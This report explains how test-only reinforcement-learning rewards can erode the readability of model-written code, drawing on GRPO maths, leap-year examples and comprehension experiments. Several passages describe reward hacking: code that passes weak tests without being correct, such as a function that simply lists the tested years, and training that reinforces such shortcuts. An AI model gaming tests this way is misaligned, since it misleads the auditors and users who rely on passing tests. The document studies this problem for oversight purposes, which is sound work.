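# How training on test results affects the readability of model-written code

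## Training on test results and what it means to audit code

A code model is a language model that writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Companies first train it to predict text, much of it code that people wrote, and to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, each program receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make programs with high rewards more likely. The reward usually comes from running the program. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that such rewards remained dominant even as the number of alternatives grew.

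Outcome-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards the result of a model's output. For code, the reward depends only on whether the program passes its tests. This is practical because a computer can calculate the reward as often as training requires, without a human judge. But code earns no extra reward for being easy to follow, and people still have to decide whether to trust these programs. The worry is that enough of this training could produce programs that pass their tests but that nobody can check.

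### The training loop

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open model. The coding stage used 29,405 Python problems, many of them from programming contests, and every problem came with tests. Some tests call a function and compare its return value with the correct one. Others give the program text as input and compare what it prints with the expected output.

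In each round, the model received 128 problems and wrote 64 programs for each, 8,192 in all. A script extracted the code from each answer and ran it in an isolated environment on at most 50 of the problem's tests, using the same tests for all 64 programs. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every selected test and 0 otherwise. Each round ended with eight small updates to the model. After 33 rounds, the model solved 75.9% of problems at the first attempt on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, up from 68.6% before training.

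The update works by comparison within a group. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set out a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each program an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 programs for a problem and four of them pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to write the four passing programs and less likely to write the other twelve. If all 16 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chang and colleagues therefore discarded, before training, any problem the model had solved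 on all four attempts. In the example above, the four passing programs receive the same advantage however readable they are, and the formal argument that a test-only reward does not protect readability starts from this equality.

Some developers instead give partial credit by rewarding the pass rate, the share of a problem's tests that a program passes. This reward still depends only on test results. Li and colleagues compared it with the all-or-nothing reward on three models and found no reliable gain, because a high pass rate is a poor sign that a program is nearly right. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it scored higher than an attempt with the right method and a small mistake. Li and colleagues also had a language model sort failed attempts into fixable ones and dead ends. In 116 of the 318 problems that had both, the best dead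 end had a higher pass rate than the best fixable attempt.

Training may also keep the new model close to the reference model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The usual method is a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a method for training models to write concise test suites, includes such a constraint. Chang and colleagues set the penalty to zero for most of the coding stage and later added a nominal one to keep training stable, and Li and colleagues used none. The penalty matters for readability because the reference model learned its habits of naming and layout largely from human code, and under a test-only reward no other term in the objective pulls the new model back towards those habits.

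### Weak tests

This loop depends on its tests, which come from different sources. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes having models write several candidate tests for a task and keeping those that win a majority vote. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from changes that programmers made to real projects. The tests must fail before the original change and pass after it, and an automated judge then assesses whether they enforce the behaviour the task requires. These precautions address the known problem of weak tests, which some incorrect programs pass.

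*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. A correct change converts the password to text first, in case someone has supplied a number. The project's test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five changes by AI systems passed without including the conversion.

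The task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for about half of the benchmark. They then retested 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, all written by 30 leading coding agents (systems in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself). Of these changes, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

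Those tests were used to grade finished systems. When weak tests are used for training, the model learns from the errors they let through. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 changes from the training data of an open coding agent. All had passed their tests and differed in wording from the known fix. A language model judged 6.9% of them wrong. This rate is approximate because other ways of combining two model reviews gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person labelled any of the cases.

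Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests attached to a real change may reject other acceptable solutions, because they were written to validate that one change. An auditor is mainly concerned with bad programs being put into use, whereas this strictness causes good ones to be rejected.

### Why anyone reads code that passes

An auditor reads a program to decide whether it is correct and safe to use. Tests only sample a program's behaviour, trying some inputs and checking some of the results. The auditor looks for what the tests missed, such as an untried input, a file the program deletes along the way, or an opening for an attacker. Working code often has security holes. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, cites a benchmark called BaxBench, in which attacks succeeded against around half of each model's functionally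 correct server programs. Tests also can't separate good code from bad once nearly everything passes, and Kadam notes that the leading system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026.

Software maintainers often reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after adjusting for their strictness with human-written changes, of which they accepted only 68% although the projects had merged them all. Their reasons included failure to fix the problem, damage to other code, and bad style, so only some of the rejections were for errors that the tests missed. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5,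 which is well behind current ones.

It is less certain how much of this reading still happens. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 56% said they inspect the changed lines, and 38% said they rely on automated tests. About half (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what the agents produce. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits.

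Public records suggest less reading than that. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that agents had submitted to popular projects. It found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents, though a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. If human attention is this scarce, it matters a great deal how much an auditor can learn about a program in a few minutes.

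### Legibility and readability

Legibility is how accurately and quickly an auditor can tell a correct program from an incorrect one by examining the code. It depends on the auditor as well as the program, because an expert may quickly find a bug that a beginner would miss.

*Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) quotes a standard definition by the researchers Buse and Weimer that matches the everyday sense of readability, "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand". Code that is easy to read is usually also easy to judge accurately, but not always. A faulty function with tidy layout, sensible names and a confident comment is pleasant to read, which may lead an auditor to approve it. Such readable but faulty code lowers legibility by raising the false approval rate, the share of incorrect programs that auditors accept as correct.

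Oliveira and colleagues reviewed 54 studies of how people read code and found that researchers used "readability", "legibility" and "understandability" for overlapping things. They proposed following linguistics and design, where legibility concerns only how easily the eye can pick out the elements of a text. In that usage, indentation, spacing and blank lines affect a program's legibility, while its structure and the meaning of its names affect its readability. Auditing depends on the wider sense, whether a person can judge the program. An automatic formatter can fix bad indentation without making the logic any easier to check.

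### A leap-year function in two versions

A year is a leap year if 400 divides it. Otherwise it is not a leap year if 100 divides it. Otherwise it is a leap year exactly when 4 divides it. A direct version in Python follows the rules in that order:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    if y % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return y % 4 == 0
```

The sign `%` gives the remainder after division, so `y % 400 == 0` means that 400 divides the year. The following version is also correct:

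```python
def is_leap(y):
    return not y % (16 if not y % 25 else 4)
```

To see why the function works, a reader has to know that Python treats a remainder of zero as "false", which `not` turns into "true". The function checks whether the year is divisible by 25. If it is, the function checks whether it is also divisible by 16, and if not, whether it is divisible by 4. Since 25 × 16 = 400 and the two numbers share no factor greater than 1, a multiple of 25 is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. The reader has to consider separately years such as 1950, which are multiples of 25 but not of 100. These are not multiples of 4, so they cannot be multiples of 16, and the function correctly returns "false". A year that is not divisible by 25 is not divisible by 100 either, so it is a leap year if it is divisible by 4.

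Replacing 16 with 8 makes the function treat every multiple of 200 as a leap year, so it is wrong about one year in every 400, including 1800 and 2200. It still gives the right answer for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, which look like a sensible set of tests because they include an ordinary year, an ordinary leap year, and both a leap and a non-leap century year. Fifty years picked at random would miss the fault about 88% of the time, and a tester would need about 277 random years for an even chance of catching it. Testing 400 consecutive years would be certain to catch it, since the calendar rule repeats after that, but few real programs have so few cases to check.

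The same mistake in the direct version would be writing 200 instead of 400. The two faulty functions agree on every year, so no test can tell them apart, but anyone who knows the calendar rule will look for 400 in the direct version and find 200. Neither 16 nor 8 appears in any statement of the rule, so an auditor of the compressed version has to redo the arithmetic to learn which is correct. Experiments on programmers test impressions like this, but here the extra work is plain from the code. A comment noting that 25 × 16 = 400 would remove much of that work without changing what the function does.

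If those four years are the only tests, a reward based only on test results gives all four functions a score of 1, whether they are direct or compressed, right or wrong. Does training on test results over hundreds of thousands of programs make code less legible? How can one tell, if the tests don't measure legibility? And what does a model lose by keeping its code legible, especially in correct solutions it would otherwise have found?

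## Why a test-only reward does not protect readability

Under a test-only reward, all passing programs receive the same score, so the reward favours neither clear nor obscure code among them. In an idealised version of training, the proportion of passing programs that are clear stays the same, though the average across all programs, including those that fail, may become easier or harder to read. Real training differs from this ideal in several ways, and most of the case for expecting harm to readability depends on those differences.

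### The ideal case

For any problem, a model assigns a probability to every program it might write. Call this probability π_ref(y) for the reference model and π(y) for the new one, where y is a program, and let r(y) be the program's reward. Training with a KL penalty looks for the new model that maximises

expected reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The expected reward is the average reward over the programs that the new model writes. For a pass/fail reward, this is the model's pass rate. The divergence is the average of log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) over the same programs. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every program, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

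*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each program to zero:

r(y) − β × (log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each program starts from its reference probability, and the only thing that changes its standing relative to other programs is its reward.

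Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the pass/fail case. Every passing program has its probability multiplied by exp(1 ÷ β), and every failing one by 1, before the division by Z. For two passing programs a and b, the shared factors cancel:

π(a) ÷ π(b) = π_ref(a) ÷ π_ref(b)

If the reference model was three times as likely to write the direct leap-year function as the compressed one, the trained model is too, however high its pass rate climbs. The same is true of any two failing programs. Training moves probability from the failing group to the passing group and changes nothing inside either. (With partial credit, the argument applies to any two programs that pass the same share of the tests.)

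The effect on average legibility follows directly. Suppose each program had a legibility score. The model's mean score on the problem is the pass rate times the mean for passing programs, plus the failure rate times the mean for failing programs. Those two means stay fixed, so

change in mean legibility = (new pass rate − old pass rate) × (mean of passing programs − mean of failing programs)

In an invented example, the pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.95, while passing programs average 6.0 out of 10 for readability and failing programs average 7.0. The overall mean then falls from 6.60 to 6.05. Failing programs could score higher if they are short, simple attempts that skip the hard cases. If the two scores are swapped, as might be right if the failing programs are muddled, the mean rises from 6.40 to 6.95. The direction of the change therefore depends on which group is more readable, and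 that has to be measured.

Dymetman also gives a formula for the β that produces a chosen pass rate, in which 1/β is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new odds of passing to the old odds. Here the odds rise from 2:3 to 19:1, a factor of 28.5, so β must be about 0.30.

An auditor may see only the programs that passed the tests. In the ideal case, the auditor would then see no change on a given problem, since passing programs average 6.0 before and after training. The average across many problems can still change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's pass rate rises from 90% to 95% on an easy problem whose solutions score 7, and from 10% to 90% on a hard one whose solutions score 5. The average score of passing programs drops from 6.8 to about 6.0, even though the model writes passing solutions to each problem just as it did before. To show that training changed how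 a model writes, a study has to compare solutions to the same problems.

### A weak penalty, or none

The cancellation happens only when β is above zero. When β is zero, only the pass rate counts, and Dymetman points out that every model that always passes ties for best. These include a model that writes only one program for each problem, which could be the most cryptic one that passes. Training with little or no penalty is common, as in the work of Chang and colleagues and Li and colleagues.

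*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for dropping the KL penalty, which discourages the new model from moving far from a reference model. When the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, the penalty keeps the new model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. A rule that checks answers does not need this protection, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and computing needed to run the reference model. This argument is reasonable for correctness, but it does not carry over to readability, which a test-only reward does not measure however close the new model stays to the old one.

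In theory, a small penalty for departing from the reference model should be enough to protect readability. As the penalty's weight, β, shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution approaches the reference model with its failing programs removed and the passing ones in their original proportions. Dymetman doubts that training reaches this solution, because a language model builds its output piece by piece. It can easily learn to produce one valid output, but it is hard to match the right proportions across all of them.

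The problem appears in a toy example with 27 possible three-symbol strings, nine of which are valid because their first and last symbols match. The trained model could see only the preceding symbol. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three of the valid strings, although the other six should have kept about 49%. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on one string. Collapse also occurred at small β when the model could see both earlier symbols and so could have represented the right answer. In that case, starting from the solution for a larger β made the collapse much milder.

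The form of the penalty also matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with the usual penalty left a model with a single style of solution, while a reversed version preserved several. The reversed penalty averages over what the reference model writes, so it becomes large when the trained model stops doing something the reference model did. It would therefore protect the reference model's style whether that style was clear or obscure.

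### Few samples

GRPO, which compares programs within a group, uses a limited number of samples. Suppose four of 16 programs pass, three written in a compressed style and one in a direct style. All four have the same advantage, but the update reinforces the compressed style three times and the direct style once. The compressed style is then more likely to appear in the next round, where it receives even more of the reinforcement.

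In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) tested this loop in a small simulation with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and no penalty. Even when the three correct outputs started out equally likely, one of them came to dominate in all five runs. Which one dominated was arbitrary, with one output dominating in three runs and the other two in one run each. When the correct outputs started with odds of 4 to 2 to 1, the one that started out most likely dominated every time.

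A style that has become rare is hard to bring back because training can reinforce it only when it appears. If a model writes in some style 1% of the time, the chance that the style appears at least once is about 15% in 16 programs and 47% in 64. In rounds where it does not appear, it tends to become less likely relative to the styles that do.

This process does not require sampling noise. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analysed exact, noise-free updates. When two outputs earn the same above-average reward, the more likely one becomes increasingly favoured over the other, at a rate proportional to the gap between their probabilities. However, their analysis gives each output its own adjustable score, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all its programs.

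This process does not inherently favour obscure code. If the reference model's most common passing style is clear, which is plausible for a model that learned mostly from human code, the training loop will usually strengthen that style. But a style can also become dominant for reasons unrelated to its readability. Restoring variety would not by itself solve this problem. Lochab and colleagues propose a correction that pushes all correct outputs towards equal probability, which would make a rare, cryptic solution as likely as a common, clear one.

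Actual language models have also converged on one style. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematics data in which each source had a recognisable format. Some answers were short Python programs and others were ordinary prose. They then used reinforcement learning to reward only correct final answers to school mathematics problems. In the main experiment, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost entirely in one of the Python formats before it had finished its first pass through the training problems.

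Models usually settled on the format in which they had been most accurate, but not always. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in one Python format and 28% in another, then switched to the less common one. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the more common format in the original training data, the model settled on that format instead, even though its answers in that format were less accurate, and overall accuracy was lower. Making the penalty ten times as strong preserved some prose answers, with about the same first-attempt accuracy.

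The reward also changed small stylistic habits. A model previously trained on only one of the Python sources increasingly adopted that source's conventions, which include repeating the question in a description at the top of the program and adding no other comments. It also came to use one kind of quotation mark around the description, which has no effect on the answer. The experiment shows that a correctness reward can shift style, but Zhao and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the programs, so it does not show whether the shift helps or hurts readers.

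### Length bias in GRPO

Some versions of GRPO also reinforce shorter passing responses more strongly than longer ones. Liu and colleagues explain that the original algorithm divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In the earlier example of four passes among 16 attempts, a passing response has an advantage of +1.73. Each token therefore receives a push of 0.0173 if the response is 100 tokens long, but only 0.0043 if it is 400 tokens long.

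Among failing responses, the bias favors longer ones. Their advantage is −0.58, so each token in a failing response of 400 tokens is discouraged a quarter as strongly as each token in one of 100. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. Their corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In a test on mathematics problems, a model of 1.5 billion parameters gave substantially shorter incorrect responses when trained with Dr. GRPO than with ordinary GRPO.

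Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with GRPO gave longer responses when it was wrong than when it was right. That fits the predicted bias, but harder problems could also produce this pattern by causing both longer responses and more mistakes. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is modest because correct and incorrect responses contribute about equally to each update. It describes a stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO, where correct responses dominate the updates and the model's responses keep getting shorter.

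A preference for short correct responses could make code more readable by removing clutter, or less readable by favouring something like the compressed leap-year function. But the preference applies to the whole response, which may be mostly reasoning written before the program, so a model could halve its reasoning and leave its code unchanged. Kadam, whose review runs to October 2026, knew of no study that had measured whether long reasoning leads to long code, and noted that the work on GRPO's length bias did not examine code quality.

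### Missed cases and redundant checks

Under an all-or-nothing reward, one missed case costs everything. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, observe that even code too malformed to run earns the same zero as code that runs and fails every test. An unnecessary check, on the other hand, costs nothing as long as it does not break the program or make it too slow. Here is the direct leap-year function with two checks added:

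```python
def is_leap(y):
    if y is None:
        return False
    if not isinstance(y, int):
        y = int(y)
    if y % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if y % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return y % 4 == 0
```

The first check handles a missing year, and the second converts anything that is not a whole number. If every test supplies a whole number, neither check has any effect and the reward is still 1. But an auditor now has to work out whether the year can be missing and, if it can, whether the code should answer that it was not a leap year or raise an error that would reveal the missing date. An auditor may want such checks in a program that takes input from strangers. If the rest of the program already guarantees a whole number, they are extra code to read and may hide a fault elsewhere.

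In the ideal derivation, training does not change the odds that the model includes the check on a problem where the check makes no difference. The pressure to add it comes from problems where it does matter. Suppose one problem in 20 has a hidden test with a missing value, and the model can't tell which one from the description. Always adding the check then raises the expected reward by up to 0.05 and never lowers the reward on any problem. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, a habit that raises the reward on one can spread to the other 19.

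Programmers in online discussions have proposed this as the reason models became better at writing working code but worse at writing code that is clean and idiomatic (written the way experienced users of the language would expect). They describe the original GPT-4's code as clear but often broken, and say that models from early 2025 checked for conditions that could never arise. This is a hypothesis based on impressions of a few programs, and the models also differed in size, training data and much else. One participant reported that a newer model left out comments and sometimes deleted existing ones, which a tendency to write overly cautious code does not obviously explain.

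Long code has other possible causes. Many models are also trained on human preferences, and Kadam cites research in which longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward from that kind of training. Separating the explanations would require comparing one model's code for the same problems before and after training on tests, and counting the checks that no input can trigger.

### Special cases for weak tests

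The derivation counts any program that passes, so with weak tests, training moves probability towards some wrong programs as well. The four leap-year tests from earlier (1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024) would give full reward to this function:

```python
def is_leap(y):
    return y in (2000, 2024)
```

A leap-year function can pass its tests by listing the two tested years that should return "true". Anyone who knows the calendar would reject it at once, so such an obvious special case does little harm to legibility. A special case buried among ordinary-looking conditions is harder to spot, and the tests reward both equally. If a model often finds it easier to pass the tests than to solve the problem, training will reinforce its shortcuts, whatever form they take. A training experiment described below, which used only two tests, is relevant to this problem.

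Code that passes a benchmark's ordinary tests can fail more thorough ones. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model of about seven billion parameters on test results and evaluated it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and on HumanEval+, which adds edge cases to the same problems. Training raised the score from 88.4% to 91.5% on the original tests and from 84.1% to 85.4% on the harder ones. These are gains of five problems and two, a difference too small to show that the training encouraged shortcuts. However, about 6% of the trained model's solutions passed the original tests but failed the harder ones.

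### No later use of the code

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt, from the task description to the reward. In a loop like the one Chang and colleagues used, the episode ends when the tests finish, and the program is not used again. Much of the value of readable code to people comes later, when somebody has to fix it or add to it. Any difficulty they have then comes too late to affect the reward.

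Longer episodes might make a test-only reward encourage some readability. A coding agent edits files over many steps and may have to reread what it wrote earlier. If it cannot follow that code, it could fail the final tests. The effect could be stronger if the task required the agent to keep extending its own program. But the reward would then depend on whether the model, rather than a person, can work with the code. Two copies of a model might both understand conventions that would baffle a human auditor. Developers can also make readability part of the reward, but they would then need a way to measure it.

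## What experiments on programmers show about readable code

The most direct way to measure readability is to give people a program and a task and see how well they do. Researchers have done this since the 1970s, often changing one feature of the code at a time, such as its names or layout. Several of these features affect how fast or accurately people work, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Most of the tasks differ from an audit, in which the reader does not know whether anything is wrong.

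### How a comprehension experiment works

Controlled experiments, in which participants perform a programming task based on some code, are central to research on code comprehension (Feitelson, 2022). The task may be to predict what a program prints, find a bug or make a change. Researchers prepare versions of the program that do the same thing but differ in one feature, and randomly assign each participant one version. They then compare how often people succeed with each version and how long they take.

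A program is easier to understand the second time, so researchers avoid testing anyone on two versions of it. They can give each version to a separate group, but then they need many participants to even out differences in skill. Alternatively, every participant can work with every variant of the feature being studied, each time in a different program, so that researchers can compare each person's results across variants.

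Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, used the second design to study identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. They recruited 72 professional developers who worked in the language C#. Each developer looked for one defect in each of three 15-line functions. One function used whole words as names, another used three-letter abbreviations, and another used single letters. Here is the faulty line of one function in all three styles:

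```
result[index + 1] = second;
rsl[idx + 1] = scn;
e[f + 1] = h;
```

The function is meant to join two lists of equal length, but the line that should put the second list after the first adds 1 instead of the length of a list. Comments at the top of every version stated the function's purpose and what each name stood for. When developers found the defect, they pressed a key to stop the clock, and then had to describe and correct it.

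Developers found 0.78 defects per minute when the names in the code were whole words, about 19% more than when they were abbreviations (0.65) or single letters (0.66). The standardised effect size was 0.32, which is the average difference divided by how much it varied between developers. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 63% of developers would be faster with words. The same developers also looked for syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon, which a reader can spot without understanding the program. The type of name made no significant difference to that task, so words probably help people understand the code rather than just see it better.

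In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and Holt found a similar benefit among 88 Java developers, who located defects about 14% faster when the names were longer and more descriptive. The effect was clear only for the more experienced developers, so an experiment on beginners could miss a benefit to expert auditors.

Short names are not always worse. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (2021) describes a survey in which programmers strongly associated certain letters with certain types and meanings. Hofmeister and colleagues deliberately removed these associations by assigning letters in alphabetical order, so the loop counter that most programmers would call `i` became `f`. Their result shows that meaningless letters make code harder to understand, but familiar letters may do so less.

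### Small confusing constructs

People misread some code because of a single expression. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, called the smallest such patterns "atoms of confusion". They collected 19 candidates, mostly from a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, and wrote a plainer equivalent for each example. Their 73 participants predicted the output of snippets that averaged four lines. For 15 of the 19 patterns, people made significantly more mistakes with the version containing the pattern than with the plainer one. In a second experiment, with 43 participants and longer programs, removing the patterns also reduced errors.

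Langhout and Aniche repeated the first experiment with 132 computer science students and 14 patterns (*Atoms of Confusion in Java*, 2021). About 37% of answers were wrong when the code contained a pattern and 13% when it did not. Seven patterns individually had a statistically significant effect. For example, students gave the wrong output in 16 of 20 attempts when the code contained `013`, which Java treats as a base-eight number equal to 11, and in 10 of 22 when the code did the conversion explicitly.

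Langhout and Aniche report that mistakes were 2.7 to 56 times more likely with these seven patterns, but these figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the change in probability when errors are common. For example, using the logical operators "and" and "or" to decide whether a later step runs raised the error rate from 29% to 81%, nearly a threefold increase, but the odds ratio was 11. The figure of 56 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 999.

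The compressed leap-year function contains a related construct, an expression that chooses between 16 and 4. The C version was one of the 15 confirmed patterns. In Java, students made six errors in 29 attempts with the construct and none in 27 without it. With so few attempts, that difference was too small to be significant.

Patterns of this kind are common in working software. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted the 15 confirmed patterns in 14 large C and C++ projects and found one every 23 lines on average. Programmers who see them this often may learn to read them correctly. More recent studies have questioned how much harm the patterns do in real development, according to *How Does Experience Influence Developer Perceptions of Atoms of Confusion* (2026), a plan for a new experiment.

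### Indentation

Some experiments on indentation have found very large effects, and others have found none. In *Indentation in Source Code*, Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues gave ten students and ten professional developers Java programs made up of `if` statements, many of them nested, and asked what each program would print. Each program had 48 lines, not counting brackets. Participants took an average of 48 seconds to reach the right answer with indented code and 134 seconds without indentation. When an answer was wrong, the experimenter told the participant and kept the clock running, so these times include time spent on mistakes. Students and professionals did not differ significantly.

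Indentation helped participants see what they could skip. With indentation, they took 60 seconds when they had to check every condition and 39 seconds when they could skip whole blocks. Without indentation, they took about 145 seconds in both cases, presumably because they could not easily see where a block ended.

In *Indentation*, Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues asked 22 participants, mostly students, to work out the output of 17-line Java programs indented by zero, two, four or eight spaces. Indentation had no detectable effect on accuracy, time or perceived difficulty. A sample of 22 could easily miss a small effect, but an effect as large as the one Morzeck and colleagues reported should have been visible.

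The most likely explanation is that Bauer and colleagues' programs had loops and running totals, so participants had to do the same step-by-step calculation whatever the layout. Morzeck and colleagues argue that such complexity can hide the effect of indentation, and they expect a much smaller effect in ordinary code than in their own artificial programs. They also describe a 2010 experiment by Albayrak and Davenport that was closer to an audit, in which 88 first-year students looked for functional faults in about 100 lines of Java. The students found 25% fewer faults when the code was badly indented.

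Training is unlikely to remove indentation from Python programs, because Python uses it to group lines. For a study of training, the more useful lesson is that two experiments on the same feature can produce completely different results because they gave programmers different problems.

### Control flow and helper functions

Training could more easily change a program's control flow, the order in which it carries out its steps. Langhout and Aniche summarise an experiment in which Ajami and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately 220 professional programmers interpreted snippets that did similar things in different ways. Loops were much harder to interpret than `if` statements, and loops that counted down were harder than loops that counted up. Conditions were also harder to understand when they contained a negation, and the compressed leap-year function contains two negations.

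These comparisons do not settle whether splitting a long function into several helper functions makes it easier to check. The indentation results give one reason to think it does, since a call to a well-named helper shows readers a block of work they can skip. But an auditor cannot assume the name is accurate. If the fault is inside the helper, the auditor has to open it and keep two pieces of code in mind. A direct test would present the same logic both ways, with the fault sometimes in a helper and sometimes outside it.

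The effects of names and control flow may also interact. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants predict the output of Python and JavaScript functions after names and control flow have been changed, separately and together. Some versions have misleading names rather than uninformative ones. The difference matters for auditing because a reader who sees a variable called `e` knows to look up what it holds, but has no such cue to check a plausible but false name.

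### Why performance is better evidence than ratings

People do not always notice what confuses them, so asking them how readable a program is, though easier than testing them, can miss problems. One of Langhout and Aniche's patterns converts 1.99 to a whole number, which Java does by dropping the fraction. Students got this wrong in 13 of 23 attempts, compared with one of 19 when the code made the rounding explicit. Yet only eight of 28 students who saw both versions side by side picked the less explicit one as more confusing.

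People can also think code is easier to work with when their performance does not measurably improve. Morzeck and colleagues varied whether brackets marked the start and end of each block. Participants rated the programs with brackets as less mentally demanding but were not significantly faster with them. The researchers had also expected the brackets to help. Similarly, a training method that people rate highly could produce code that looks better but is no easier to check.

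A correct answer doesn't prove understanding either. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues, 2020), 14 students and professionals explained their reasoning aloud as they predicted the output of eight snippets each. Some reached the right answer without understanding the code, and some made mistakes unrelated to the pattern under test. Auditors who only approve or reject code can be right by luck even more easily. Asking them to point to the fault, as Hofmeister and colleagues did, exposes many lucky guesses.

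### How far the results apply to auditing

Wyrich and colleagues reviewed 95 of these experiments in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022). They use Hofmeister and colleagues' study of names to show how many decisions go into one experiment, including how to measure comprehension, who should write the snippets and where to find participants. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, add that none of the 95 experiments tested people on code they had written themselves. This is not a drawback for this report, since auditors usually read other people's code.

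A more serious limit is that the experiments used short pieces of code. The code averaged four lines in the first experiment on confusing constructs, had 15 lines in the one on names, and reached only about 100 lines in those on indentation, whereas a coding agent may change several files in a large project. Hofmeister and colleagues suspect that good names help even more in larger programs, but they also point out that developers may memorise a project's common abbreviations and no longer have trouble with them. A short experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

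Many participants in these experiments are students. In Langhout and Aniche's study, 60% of the 96 people who reported their background were first-year students. Testing students may overstate the harm from unfamiliar constructs that a professional would recognise at once, or understate the benefit of names that only an expert can use.

The experiments also differ in how they handle the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Morzeck and colleagues measured the time to a correct answer, whereas Langhout and Aniche set no time limit and counted mistakes. In Ajami and colleagues' experiment, the time people took on a snippet was unrelated to the number of errors they made. Langhout and Aniche noticed that students answered one of the base-eight snippets unusually fast, perhaps because they jumped to the wrong conclusion. An auditor who does this could approve a faulty program quickly, which would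 look like a success if only speed were measured.

Finally, the tasks test different skills. Someone predicting an output follows the program for one input, so they could correctly work out that the faulty compressed leap-year function returns "true" for 2024 and never notice that it is wrong about 1800. Bug-finding is closer to auditing, but the developers in the names experiment knew that every function contained a defect. Hofmeister and colleagues suggest that knowing this helped people read the code and so may have made good names look less valuable than they are.

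### Scoring an audit

An auditor can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a correct program or approving an incorrect one, and overall accuracy does not distinguish between them. If 90% of programs are correct, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 90% of the time. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. Its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"):

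d′ = z(share of correct programs approved) − z(share of incorrect programs approved)

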